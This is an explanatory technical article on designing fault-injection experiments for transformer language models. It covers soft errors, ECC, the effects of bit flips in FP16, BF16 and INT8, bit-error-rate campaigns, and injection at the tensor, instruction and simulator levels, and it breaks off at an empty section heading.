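# Designing fault injection for large transformers: where to inject, how to specify the fault, and how to compare results

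## What does it mean to inject a fault into a transformer?

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a value in a running system and observing the effect. Engineers have done it since the 1970s, when they shorted connections on circuit boards to see whether the machine kept working. Today they mostly do it in software, by changing a number in memory or in the middle of a calculation. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models (LLMs), this means changing one or more of the model's billions of numbers while it runs and then examining the text it produces. Some of these numbers are weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. Others are activations, the intermediate results the model computes for each input.

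### Soft errors and error-correcting memory

Hardware sometimes corrupts values on its own. A soft error is a transient error that does this without damaging the device. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists temperature and voltage fluctuations and strikes by high-energy particles among the causes, and a single flipped bit as the most common result. Smaller transistors and lower operating voltages make chips more susceptible, and so does radiation, which is why this literature often discusses satellites. The size of the error depends heavily on which bit flips. A weight of 0.5 in 16-bit floating point becomes 32,768 if its highest exponent bit flips, and about 0.5005 if its lowest fraction bit does.

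Server memory uses error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with each word of data, typically 8 for every 64. The hardware uses these bits to repair any single flipped bit and to detect, but not repair, two. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan et al., 2025) analyses 855 days of error logs from a system with 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs. Single-bit memory errors do not appear in those logs, because ECC corrects them automatically. A double-bit error triggers a recovery procedure in which the GPU replaces the faulty memory row with a spare. A100 and H100 GPUs can also terminate any process using the bad address to stop the error from spreading.

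ECC cannot catch arithmetic errors. If a multiplier produces a wrong product, the memory stores it with valid check bits. Researchers therefore separate memory faults from computation faults. A memory fault is a corrupted stored value, such as a weight, that stays wrong until something overwrites it. A computation fault is a wrong result from one calculation, which they model as a changed activation.

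Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, assume working ECC. They flip one or two bits for a computation fault and always two for a memory fault, since ECC would have repaired one. This doesn't quite match the field data, because ECC would normally detect two flipped bits in one protected word, and on an A100 the error might well end the process. Sun and colleagues instead let the model continue with the corrupted weight, so their memory results probably describe cases where detection or containment fails. Cui and colleagues found one such failure, an uncontained memory error that persisted for 17 days because no monitoring was in place to trigger a GPU reset.

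### Masked, silent or detected

A fault can end in three ways. A masked fault leaves the outcome of interest unchanged. Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result with no error signal. A detected unrecoverable error (DUE) crashes or halts the run, as when an A100 terminates a process after a double-bit error. Error logs record DUEs but not SDCs, which is a good reason to produce SDCs deliberately.

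Whether a fault counts as masked or as an SDC depends on the definition. Chai and colleagues count any deviation from the fault-free output as an SDC, even a single changed token (a word or a fragment of one), so a harmless synonym counts. For multiple-choice and mathematics questions, Sun and colleagues instead compare the final answer with the correct answer, so a fault that scrambles some of the working but leaves the right answer is masked. Taken literally, their rule also counts a wrong answer as an SDC when the model gets the question wrong without the fault too. They allow for this in their main measure by dividing the score under faults by the score without them.

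### One injection run

An experiment begins with a control, called the golden run, in which the model runs on the same prompt with no fault. The experimenter saves the output to compare with the faulty run's output. This comparison requires a model that gives the same output every time it runs without a fault. LLMs often don't do this by default, because they pick each token partly at random. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) therefore uses greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. Otherwise, an experimenter could mistake a random change in wording for the effect of a fault.

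The experimenter next chooses an injection point, meaning which tensor (an array of numbers) to corrupt and when in the computation to corrupt it. Sun and colleagues randomly select a block of the model, a layer within the block, a position in that layer's weights or outputs, and the bits to flip. For computation faults during text generation, they also randomly select the generation step.

Corrupting a value takes a few lines of code. For an activation, experimenters usually use a hook, a function that a framework such as PyTorch calls before or after a module runs and that can alter the module's tensors. The hook flips the bit in the layer's output, and the rest of the model computes with the altered value. For a weight, the experimenter can edit the stored number before the run starts. Unless the model crashes, it runs to the end, and the experimenter compares the result with the fault-free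 golden run or a reference answer.

The last step is to restore the model, which takes work mainly when the fault is in the weights. The model recomputes its activations on the next run, so a flipped activation disappears once the experimenter removes or disarms the hook, but a flipped weight remains until the experimenter restores it. Sun and colleagues flip the same two bits back after each run, while *GoldenTransformer* (Howard, 2025) clones the original parameters when needed and reverts to them. If restoration fails, every later run contains the old fault as well as its own.

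One run tests one location, so to characterise a whole transformer, researchers run a campaign of many injections under one fault model. The fault model is the full specification of what they corrupt, how, how often and for how long. Sun and colleagues performed over 13 million injections, which took about 4,800 GPU hours. They injected one fault per inference, reasoning that two independent faults are extremely unlikely in the milliseconds or seconds an inference takes.

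### The parts of the model

Most LLMs are stacks of near-identical decoder blocks. Llama3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 of them. For each token, the model maintains a vector $x$, called the residual stream, and every attention and MLP layer adds its output to it. In Llama3.2-1B, $x$ holds 2,048 numbers. A Llama-type block transforms $x$ as follows.

1. The first normalisation divides $x$ by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Call the result $a$.
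2. Three weight matrices project $a$ to a query $q = W_Q a$, a key $k = W_K a$ and a value $v = W_V a$.
3. Attention takes the dot product of the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, divides by the square root of the key's length, and applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The result is the average of the values under those weights. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries.
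4. The output projection $W_O$ combines the heads' results into one vector of the same width as $x$.
5. The block adds that vector to the residual stream.
6. A second normalisation rescales the updated stream. Call the result $b$.
7. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) computes $W_{down}(\sigma(W_{gate}\,b) \odot W_{up}\,b)$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gate and up projections widen the vector, and the down projection narrows it again.
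8. The block adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, which passes to the next block.

Three more parts sit outside the stack. The embedding is a table with one vector per vocabulary entry, and it supplies the starting value of the residual stream. After the last block, a final normalisation rescales the stream. The output layer, called lm_head in most code, then multiplies the stream by a matrix to give one score for each token in the vocabulary (128,256 tokens in Llama3.2-1B). Sun and colleagues injected faults only into the linear layers inside the blocks, meaning the weight matrices of steps 2, 4 and 7, because those account for most of the computation (94% in Llama2-7B at a sequence length of 1,024). Their results do not cover faults placed directly in the embedding, the normalisations or lm_head.

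To generate text, the model repeats this whole pass many times. In the prefill stage, it processes the prompt and stores the keys and values of the prompt's tokens in the KV cache. The first-token stage produces the first output token, and the decode stage produces the rest one at a time. Each decode pass reuses the cache and adds to it, so a corrupted token or cache entry can affect everything the model generates afterwards.

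### Tools built for image networks

Software for injecting faults into neural networks existed before there was much interest in injecting them into LLMs. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) duplicated a TensorFlow program's graph of operations. The duplicate could corrupt an operator's output, and the tool compared each faulty run with a golden run. In *PyTorchFI*, Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) attached hooks to convolutions, the sliding-filter operations that most image networks rely on. They flipped single bits in six image classifiers and found that a little under 1% of the flips changed the predicted class. *GoldenEye* (Mahmoud, Tambe and colleagues, 2022) added support for a range of number formats.

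The basic technique still works for language models, and Sun and colleagues describe their own hook method as similar to PyTorchFI's. PyTorchFI's interface is harder to carry over. Its setup required the height and width of the input image, and users specified a target by layer, feature map and coordinate, which has no obvious equivalent in a stack of decoder blocks. Howard complains that the older tools offer limited support for transformers and inject too coarsely, for example by zeroing random neurons. The first complaint is fair, but the second is less so because both TensorFI and PyTorchFI could flip one bit in one value.

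The GoldenEye experiments included vision transformers, so attention itself was not the obstacle. But a vision transformer classifies an image in one pass, while an LLM feeds each output token back in as input. One wrong token can therefore make the rest of the answer wrong, and the experimenter has to decide when during generation to inject the fault. The output is also harder to judge, because two different sentences may mean the same thing, whereas a predicted class either changes or stays the same. Chai and colleagues doubt that findings on convolutional networks carry over to LLMs, citing differences in architecture, tasks and metrics.

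Fault injection is harder to run on large transformers because each inference takes longer and there are more possible targets. The image networks that Mahmoud and colleagues timed typically took less than 0.2 seconds per inference, while Huang and colleagues measured about 0.8 seconds for a fault-free run of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, on a multiple-choice question. Long generated answers take longer still, and the number of possible targets runs into the billions. Transformer blocks also differ between developers: some models fuse the query, key and value matrices into a single tensor, and some have no gate projection in the MLP. A script that selects a layer by name in one model may therefore find no match in another. GoldenTransformer, by Howard, and LLMFI, by Huang and colleagues, are both meant to solve this problem.

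### The 2023 result

Udit Agarwal, Abraham Chan and Karthik Pattabiraman at the University of British Columbia instead use an injector called LLTFI. It translates a trained model into a compiler's intermediate code and corrupts individual instructions there, so it does not depend on any one machine-learning framework. In 2023 they published a study of five language models. On their project page, *Resilience Assessment of ML Models under Hardware Faults*, the team calls the models "quite resilient to transient faults overall", with large differences between inputs, architectures and tasks.

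The figures here come from a blogger's reading notes (monkemanx, 2026) on *Resilience Assessment of Large Language Models under Transient Hardware Faults*. The paper reports over 210,000 injections, each a single bit flip in a floating-point CPU instruction. Depending on the model, between 0.2% and 1.9% of them caused silent data corruption (SDC), averaging 0.9%. Flips in the high exponent bits caused most of the damage. The layers were about equally sensitive, unlike those of convolutional networks, and question answering was generally more vulnerable than filling in a missing word.

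The average is close to the figure for image classifiers, but this may be a coincidence because the injection points and the test of failure were different. Agarwal (2023), in *Resilience assessment of machine learning applications under hardware faults*, contrasts image models, which misclassify an object, with LLMs, which produce text that is wrong in meaning or grammar. UBC's page gives an example from T5, a translation model, using an English sentence that said the House rose and observed a minute's silence. One fault only changed "L'Assemblée" to "Le Parlement". Another produced "zaharie a eu l'occasion de s'exprimer", roughly "zaharie had the chance to speak", which is unrelated to the original.

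The "quite resilient" finding has limits. The 0.9% is a rate per injected fault, so it doesn't measure how often faults occur. The study covered CPUs, although most large models run on GPUs, and it left out memory faults because ECC usually protects memory. Only two of the five models, T5 and GPT-2, generate text token by token. The others, all relatives of the older BERT model, produce their output in a single pass, much like an image classifier.

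In 2025, Sun and colleagues re-examined the 2023 conclusion using newer models, such as Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and included memory faults, which the 2023 study had excluded. Performance fell by only 2.28% on average, but by 13.09% in the worst case. When they inspected the generated text, they found significant degradation that the aggregate scores did not show. Memory faults did more harm than computation faults, and faults affected generative tasks more than multiple-choice ones.

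## How is a fault model specified?

The 2023 and 2025 studies disagree partly because they injected different faults, and only Sun and colleagues corrupted stored weights. Even for "a bit flip in a weight", the experimenter must decide how many bits to flip, which ones, in which number format, and how long the wrong value stays in place. The experimenter must also choose between injecting a fixed number of faults per run and giving every bit the same small probability of flipping, the bit error rate (BER). Two campaigns can differ on any of these choices and both be called soft-error studies.

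### Number formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. It has a sign bit $s$, an exponent field $e$ and a fraction $m$, usually called the mantissa. For ordinary values,

$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-\text{bias}} \times 1.m$$

where the bias is a fixed offset that lets the field represent negative exponents. FP16 has 5 exponent bits, 10 mantissa bits and a bias of 15, and its largest value is 65,504. BF16 has 8 exponent bits, 7 mantissa bits and a bias of 127, and reaches about $3\times10^{38}$. That is the same range as the 32-bit format FP32, with much less precision. Counting from 0 at the right, both 16-bit formats have the sign at bit 15 and the top exponent bit at bit 14. Further down the positions stop matching: bit 9 belongs to the mantissa in FP16 and to the exponent in BF16.

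INT8 stores a whole number from −128 to 127, with no exponent, and the model multiplies that number by a scale shared among many weights. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 50. Flipping the top bit of that number gives −78, or a weight of −0.78, and no single flip in the stored number can change the weight by more than 1.28. This bound is the main reason quantised weights tolerate flips well. But the scale is usually still a floating-point number, and a flip there rescales every weight that shares it.

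### What one flip does to a value

If the exponent bits are numbered from 0 at the low end, flipping bit $j$ changes the exponent by $2^j$. This multiplies the value by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of faults during training, gives this rule for finite BF16 values. It also holds for FP16 and FP32.

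In FP16, the number 0.5, or $2^{-1}$, has an exponent field of 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit, which is worth 16, changes the field to 30 and the value to $2^{15}$, or 32,768. In BF16, the exponent field of 0.5 is 126, or 01111110. Flipping its top bit, which is worth 128, changes the field to 254 and the value to $2^{127}$, about $1.7\times10^{38}$. The table gives the result of every possible single flip.

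| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result in FP16 | Result in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (sign) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 14 | 32,768 | $1.7\times10^{38}$ |
| 13 | 0.00195 | $2.7\times10^{-20}$ |
| 12 | 0.031 | $1.2\times10^{-10}$ |
| 11 | 0.125 | $7.6\times10^{-6}$ |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.00195 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.563 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.75 |
| 5 to 0 | 0.516 to 0.5005 | 0.625 to 0.504 |

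Only one of the sixteen possible bit flips in a 16-bit value produces a huge number, and that is the flip of the top exponent bit. This bit is 0 for every value smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical model, so flipping it nearly always makes the value larger. Several of the bits just below it are usually 1, and flipping those moves the value towards zero. The error then can't exceed the original value, so it is usually mild. For values of 2 or more in magnitude, the top exponent bit is already 1, and flipping it also shrinks the value.

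The rule fails at the two ends of the exponent field. Floating-point formats reserve an exponent field of all ones for infinity when the mantissa is zero and for NaN ("not a number") when it isn't. A single flip produces one of these only when exactly one exponent bit was 0. This is true of values from 1 up to just under 2 in both BF16 and FP16, so flipping the top exponent bit turns 1.0 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN. In BF16 the next such values start at $2^{64}$, far larger than anything a fault-free model computes. In FP16 they start at 256, so an unusually large activation between 256 and 512 also becomes infinity or NaN if bit 13 flips. At the other end, a field of all zeros encodes zero and some very small numbers, so flipping the top exponent bit of 2.0 gives exactly 0.

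Mantissa flips are much gentler. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, a proposal for protecting GPU memory, work out the bound. Flipping the mantissa bit with weight $2^{-(k+1)}$, where $k=0$ is the top one, gives

$$\frac{|x'-x|}{|x|} = \frac{2^{-(k+1)}}{1.m} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

Flipping one mantissa bit changes a value by at most 50%, which happens when the mantissa is zero and its top bit flips, as when 0.5 becomes 0.75. Even if every mantissa bit flips, the error stays smaller than the value itself. A campaign confined to mantissa bits, such as one of the tests in GoldenTransformer, therefore never produces the extreme values that cause the worst failures.

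A bit flip that causes only a small numerical error can still change what the model writes. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped either the top mantissa bit or the sign bit of one BF16 number in the KV cache of Qwen3-8B. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the mantissa flip altered 64% of the responses that had been correct and made 3.8% of them wrong. The sign flip causes a larger numerical error, but it made no detectable difference to the results, altering 65% and making 4.0% wrong. These flips therefore look much less harmful if the experimenter scores only the final answer rather than the full text.

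### Bit 14 in experiments

Huang and colleagues flipped one chosen bit position at a time in FP16 activations during the prefill stage. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, was 62.79% when bit 14 flipped and between 80.46% and 92.89% for the other positions. Always answering yes would score about 62%, so the bit-14 flip removed almost all of the model's ability on this test.

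The 92.89% is odd because the model scores only 84.00% with no fault. A random corruption would have to correct at least 56% of the model's mistakes, without spoiling any right answers, to reach that score. Huang and colleagues don't explain the figure. It may be a misprint for 82.89%, though that doesn't fit well with their other results. If 82.89% were the best of the other positions, the average over all sixteen could be at most 81.6%, but they report 82.71% elsewhere for computation faults in the same stage. The two experiments may have used different injection sites or sample sizes. The 92.89% isn't evidence that a flip improves the model, and it doesn't affect the gap of more than 17 points between bit 14 and the next-worst position.

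Sun and colleagues also found bit 14 to be the worst position. They grouped wrong answers to mathematics problems by the highest bit flipped, and separately examined distorted outputs, which contain repeated or meaningless tokens. None of the distorted outputs came from faults confined to the mantissa. Under memory faults, 13.28% of outputs were distorted. This is close to the 12.5% chance that two random flips in a 16-bit value include bit 14, which suggests a link. Because faults are grouped by their highest bit, one that flips both bit 14 and the sign bit, bit 15, counts under bit 15. This probably explains why bit 15 appears among the causes of distorted output for Qwen2.5-7B in the two-bit campaigns but not in the one-bit campaign.

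Chai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they flipped bits in 32-bit registers, with 500 runs per bit position. Bits 0 to 12 were almost harmless, and bits 30 and 31, the top exponent bit and the sign of an FP32 number, were the most sensitive. Flips in bits 16 to 28 seldom corrupted the output silently, but they caused DUEs in 17% to 33.4% of runs. The exponent rule doesn't predict these DUEs, which probably occur because many registers hold memory addresses, and a wrong address can halt a program whatever the model was computing.

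When an experimenter draws bit positions at random, most flips have little effect, and a few severe cases dominate the average. Always flipping bit 14 requires far fewer runs but measures a near-worst case. The two results are comparable only after correcting for how often bit 14 would flip by chance.

### Ranking the formats

Huang and colleagues found that models recover best from bit flips in quantised integers, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. Sun and colleagues, using Qwen2.5-7B, also found FP16 the most resilient of the three floating-point formats and BF16 the most vulnerable. FP16 does well because its range is small, so setting its top exponent bit multiplies a value by only 65,536, compared with about $3.4\times10^{38}$ in BF16 and FP32. BF16 and FP32 have the same exponent field, so their worst flips are equally large, but a random flip hits the exponent half the time in BF16 and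 only a quarter of the time in FP32.

FP32 has that advantage because the number of injected faults is fixed. At the same BER, an FP32 model receives twice as many flips as a BF16 one because it has twice as many bits. Each weight has one top exponent bit in either format, and that bit is equally likely to flip in both. FP32 should therefore lose most of its lead over BF16 under a BER fault model.

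### How many bits should flip?

Most fault models start from ECC. Sun and colleagues chose two-bit memory faults because ECC would not correct them, but standard server ECC, SEC-DED (single error correction, double error detection), would still detect them. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) reports that when Google's servers detected an error they could not correct, Google shut the machine down and replaced the memory module. Strictly, then, a fault model based on getting past ECC needs either three or more flips in one protected word, which Yamamoto and Matsuura note can go undetected, or hardware without ECC.

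Huang and colleagues flip a single bit, firstly because some GPUs and some on-chip memories lack full ECC. Yamamoto and Matsuura report that some cloud providers leave ECC off by default because it reduces usable memory and speed. However, their examples are workstation cards such as the RTX A6000, and the reason is weaker for the large data-centre GPUs that serve most big models. Huang and colleagues' second reason is that a single flip is the minimal perturbation. It changes the fewest bits but doesn't necessarily produce the smallest error, since flipping bit 14 of a typical weight changes its value far more than flipping its entire mantissa.

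They also tested how much the choice matters by flipping two random bits in one weight during prefill and comparing the result with single flips, using Phi on all 13 of their benchmarks. Average accuracy was 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two, which they call slightly lower resilience. The fault-free average works out to 65.54%, so the loss more than doubled, from about 1.6 points to 3.6. If bit 14 alone caused the loss, two flips would roughly double it, since they are twice as likely to include that bit. Some of the remaining increase may come from combinations of flips. For example, flipping both the top and bottom exponent bits of 0.5 gives infinity, which neither flip does alone.

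Real multi-bit errors tend to occur in clusters, so flipping bits at two random positions doesn't reproduce them. In HBM3, the stacked memory on recent data-centre GPUs, Ko and colleagues describe a component that typically drives 32 data bits per access. A single defect in it can corrupt all 32, which could be two neighbouring BF16 weights. They also cite Meta's 54-day training run for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, in which uncorrectable HBM3 errors caused 72 interruptions, about one every 18 hours. The hardware detected those errors, so they count as detected uncorrectable errors (DUEs). They are evidence that multi-bit errors happen at scale, but not of how many go undetected.

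Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, fired neutrons at a GPU's HBM2 memory and also found that the bits in multi-bit errors lie close together. They designed new codes around those patterns, which cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SEC-DED. *UniCASE* (2026), a proposal for a protected 16-bit format, comes closer to such patterns by mixing single flips with adjacent pairs (2% of faults) and adjacent triples (1%). It also includes at least one pair and one triple in every campaign, which ensures that these rare cases are tested but over-represents them when the total number of faults is small.

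### Faults in the arithmetic

Xia and colleagues exclude storage faults because error-correcting codes and integrity checks generally make them easier to detect. They instead flip four random bits in each chosen activation or gradient. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) excludes memory for a similar reason and studies accelerators running at reduced voltage. Lower voltage saves energy but slows the circuits, which produces wrong results when a computation doesn't finish within its clock cycle.

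One study simulates an accelerator that multiplies INT8 inputs and adds the products in a 32-bit integer accumulator. It flips bits in the INT32 result because an arithmetic error would appear there. It focuses on the high bits because timing errors often affect those, and several of its experiments always flip bit 30.

Flipping bit 30 changes the accumulator by $2^{30}$, about 1.07 billion. The largest possible product of two INT8 numbers is 16,384, and the longest sum in LLaMA-2-7B, one of the two models Xie and colleagues studied, has 11,008 terms. The largest correct total is therefore about 180 million, so flipping bit 30 always pushes the result far outside the legitimate range. In components that convert the result back to INT8, the conversion limits the damage by capping the error. Xie and colleagues found that damage from high-bit flips levelled off in these components, and that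 low-bit flips had negligible effect.

The fault model suits the hardware it was designed for, but it transfers less well to a GPU running a BF16 model. Such a GPU typically accumulates in FP32, where a flip follows the exponent rule and the result isn't capped at 8 bits. Always flipping bit 30 gives a severe case, so the results don't represent the average effect of a timing error. The fault model also leaves out memory faults, including the errors ECC misses, which Sun and colleagues tried to cover with their two-bit faults.

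### How long does the fault last?

Duration matters mainly for memory faults, which last until something rewrites the value. Inference never writes to the weights, so a flipped weight can stay wrong until the operator reloads the model, unless something corrects it first. Some of the servers that Schroeder and colleagues studied had a scrubber, a circuit that reads through memory and writes back corrected words, typically at a rate of 1 GB every 45 minutes.

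A fault model for memory needs to specify how long a fault lasts; otherwise, no one can use its results to estimate risk. Sun and colleagues undo each weight fault after one inference, so their figures describe the harm to one affected answer. On a live server, the same flip could affect every answer from then on, so the harm per flip may be thousands of times larger than the harm per inference.

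Other faults persist after the data is rewritten. Schroeder and colleagues found strong evidence that hard errors, caused by physical defects such as a bit stuck at one value, outnumbered soft errors in Google's fleet. A stuck bit has no effect when the correct bit already has that value, but it corrupts any data stored there later that needs the other value. Flipping a bit once and later restoring it simulates neither behaviour.

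### A fixed count or a BER?

*UniCASE* defines the bit error rate (BER) as the number of injected faults divided by the total number of bits in the model. An injector can either draw a random number for each bit and flip the bit if the number is below the BER, or flip a fixed number of bits. LLMEI, a tool that Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) present in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, supports both methods. It builds a map of the bits to flip, reinterprets each floating-point tensor as integers without changing its bits, and applies the map with an XOR operation, which inverts only the marked bits. They report that this made injection more than 1,000 times faster.

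The expected number of flips is the BER multiplied by the number of bits. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights holds $7\times10^9 \times 16 = 1.12\times10^{11}$ bits. A BER of $10^{-12}$ gives 0.11 expected flips, so about nine runs in ten contain no fault, while a BER of $10^{-9}$ gives 112. A single flip corresponds to a BER of about $9\times10^{-12}$. Sun and colleagues' assumption of one fault per inference and a BER campaign at $10^{-9}$ therefore describe very different conditions, even when both corrupt the same weights.

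Specifying faults by BER also makes bigger models look more fragile. Ko and colleagues injected random flips into the BF16 weights and activations of three models, with 100 trials at each BER. ResNet-50, an image classifier, was essentially unaffected up to $10^{-9}$, but some runs collapsed at $10^{-8}$ and most did at $10^{-7}$. Llama-3.1-8B was visibly worse at $10^{-10}$, and by $10^{-9}$ it did no better than guessing in every trial. Ko and colleagues conclude that LLMs can be significantly more fragile than convolutional networks, and suggest attention and residual connections as the likely cause.

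Size alone could produce most of that gap. Each weight has one top exponent bit, so the expected number of flips in those bits is the number of weights times the BER.

| Model | Approximate weights | BER | Expected top-exponent flips | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | $10^{-8}$ | 0.26 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | $10^{-7}$ | 2.6 | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | $10^{-10}$ | 0.12 | 11% |
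| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | $10^{-9}$ | 1.2 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | $10^{-10}$ | 0.8 | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | $10^{-9}$ | 8 | over 99.9% |

These chances closely match the collapses that Ko and colleagues observed. They also account for Llama-3.2-1B, which Ko and colleagues describe as slightly more robust than its larger relative. A non-trivial fraction of its runs collapsed at $10^{-10}$, and most did at $10^{-9}$. The calculation ignores flips in activations and assumes that one top-exponent flip is usually enough to ruin a run, so it doesn't rule out a contribution from the architecture. But a comparison at equal BER can't separate that contribution from the effect of a larger model receiving more flips. To find out whether a transformer handles a fault worse than a convolutional network, an experimenter should give each the same number of flips. The BER is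 the better choice for asking how a whole model would fare on given hardware, because a larger model has more bits at risk there.

### Where do realistic BERs come from?

Wen and colleagues tabulate typical BERs for four kinds of hardware and use them to justify testing from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$. As the BER rises across that range, the failures change from faulty reasoning to meaningless tokens. DRAM is a computer's main memory, and SRAM is the faster memory inside a chip. The expected flips below are for the same model with 7 billion 16-bit weights.

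| Hardware | BER range given by Wen and colleagues | Expected flips | Source they cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre DRAM with ECC | $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-11}$ | 0.11 to 1.1 | Schroeder and colleagues |
| On-chip SRAM, normal voltage | $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 11 to 1,120 | none |
| SRAM at reduced voltage | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,120 to 11,200 | Ganapathy and colleagues, 2017 |
| Systems exposed to radiation | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 112,000 to 1.12 million | Sullivan and colleagues |

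The citations support these ranges less well than the table suggests. Schroeder and colleagues measured 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion device hours per megabit, or roughly $2.5\times10^{-11}$ to $7\times10^{-11}$ errors per bit per hour. Converting this rate to a BER requires a time window. Wen and colleagues don't state one, and their range would need a window between one and 24 minutes. ECC also corrected the great majority of those errors before they reached the software, so treating the rate as the probability that the model reads a wrong weight considerably overstates the danger.

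The radiation row has a similar problem. Sullivan and colleagues used a high-intensity neutron beam, which produces errors much faster than natural radiation would, and reported relative error rates and patterns. To get an absolute BER for a satellite or another system in service from those results, you would also need to know how much radiation the system receives.

Wen and colleagues say they are simulating errors in on-chip SRAM, but they inject them across the model's parameters. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model occupy 14 GB, and a GPU's on-chip memory typically holds tens of megabytes, so only a small part of the model is there at any moment. A flip in the on-chip copy usually disappears when the chip loads new data over it. Applying an SRAM error rate to all the weights for a whole run therefore greatly overstates how many bits are at risk and for how long.

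Even a well-sourced average error rate would hide how unevenly errors arrive. In Google's fleet, about 8% of memory modules had any correctable error in a year, and 20% of the machines with errors produced more than 90% of the errors. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) warns that a single mean time between errors may introduce bias, and recommends using the distribution of times between errors instead. A bit error rate (BER) campaign usually assumes that every bit in every run flips independently at the same rate. Since nobody has firmly tied the BERs in these studies to the error rate of a particular machine, they are best treated as test settings for finding the rate at which a model breaks.

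### Noise, zeroing and clamping

Some experiments add Gaussian noise (random amounts drawn from a bell curve) to a tensor, set values to zero, or clamp them to a fixed range instead of flipping bits. These methods are quick, work in any number format, and can show which parts of a model are sensitive, but none of them represents a particular hardware fault. Gaussian noise usually changes many values by similar modest amounts, whereas a bit flip changes one value by an amount that may be negligible or enormous. Matching the noise to the average size of a bit-flip error doesn't help, because for 0.5 in BF16 the average over the sixteen possible flips is about $10^{37}$, nearly all of it from bit 14.

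Zeroing a value approximates some bit flips, since flipping bit 13, 12 or 11 of 0.5 in BF16 gives a result close to zero. It can't reproduce the flips that increase a value's magnitude, which cause most of the damage. Clamping removes extreme values, so it resembles a defence more than a fault.

Xie and colleagues used an artificial error of this kind alongside their bit flips, and acknowledge that it departs from their hardware model. They added errors of equal size, and varied that size and the number of errors together to keep the total constant. In resilient parts of the model, such as the key projection, a few large errors or many small ones did little harm, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors severely damaged performance. Sensitive parts, such as the attention output projection, tolerated the errors only when the total was spread over many small ones. With random bit flips,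 the experimenter can't set the size and number of errors independently, so these patterns would have been hard to see.

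## At which level of the system should the fault enter?

Most of the experiments described so far corrupt a tensor, because that is where PyTorch lets an experimenter intervene. Real faults start lower down, in a memory cell or a circuit. Many never reach a tensor, and others change form before they do. The experimenter can instead corrupt the instructions a GPU executes, or a simulation of the chip. The fault usually becomes more realistic at each step down, but the experiment becomes slower.

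### Tensors, instructions and simulated chips

Tensor-level injection changes weights or layer outputs and lets the model run at about its normal speed. Sun and colleagues ran 13 million injections at about 1.3 seconds each. However, a hook can only alter what enters or leaves a module. A GPU runs kernels, programs that load numbers from memory into registers (small storage slots next to the arithmetic units), compute with them, and write back a result. A fused kernel performs several operations in one pass without writing the intermediate values to memory, so a hook can't reach them. Registers also hold memory addresses, which aren't part of any tensor, so a tensor-level injector can't make the GPU read from the wrong address or reproduce the resulting crashes.

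Instruction-level injection can do both. NVBitFI, a tool that NVIDIA supports, intercepts kernels as they launch on a real GPU and flips a bit in a register used by a chosen instruction. Chai and colleagues' main experiments with it took about 1,750 GPU hours, or very roughly a minute per run, on models smaller than those Sun and colleagues tested. This method leaves out faults in the instruction code itself, in the scheduler that issues instructions, and in cached data. Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *GPU Reliability Assessment*, knew of no software tool that corrupts an instruction's operation code.

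To include such faults, researchers simulate the hardware. A microarchitecture-level simulator models register files and caches cycle by cycle. Yang and colleagues needed 1,258 machine-days to test 11 small GPU programs this way, compared with 10 machine-days using NVBitFI. Register-transfer-level (RTL) simulation is more detailed and follows the signals between individual registers in the chip's design. In *ENFOR-SA* (2026), Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues simulated a complete chip running just the first layer of ResNet-50, which took between 29 minutes and more than six hours depending on the configuration. *Thales* (2022) reports 2.6 billion injections and 216,000 CPU hours to cover every possible fault site for one tiny convolution layer.

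Simulation takes too much computation for a campaign on a whole LLM. Simulators also cover only hardware that someone has modelled. Chai and colleagues point out that the newest GPUs' internal designs are usually secret, so public simulators represent older ones. The simulator that Yang and colleagues used injects faults into registers, shared memory and caches but not into the arithmetic units, so it omits computation faults that begin there.

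### Instruction-level faults in six language models

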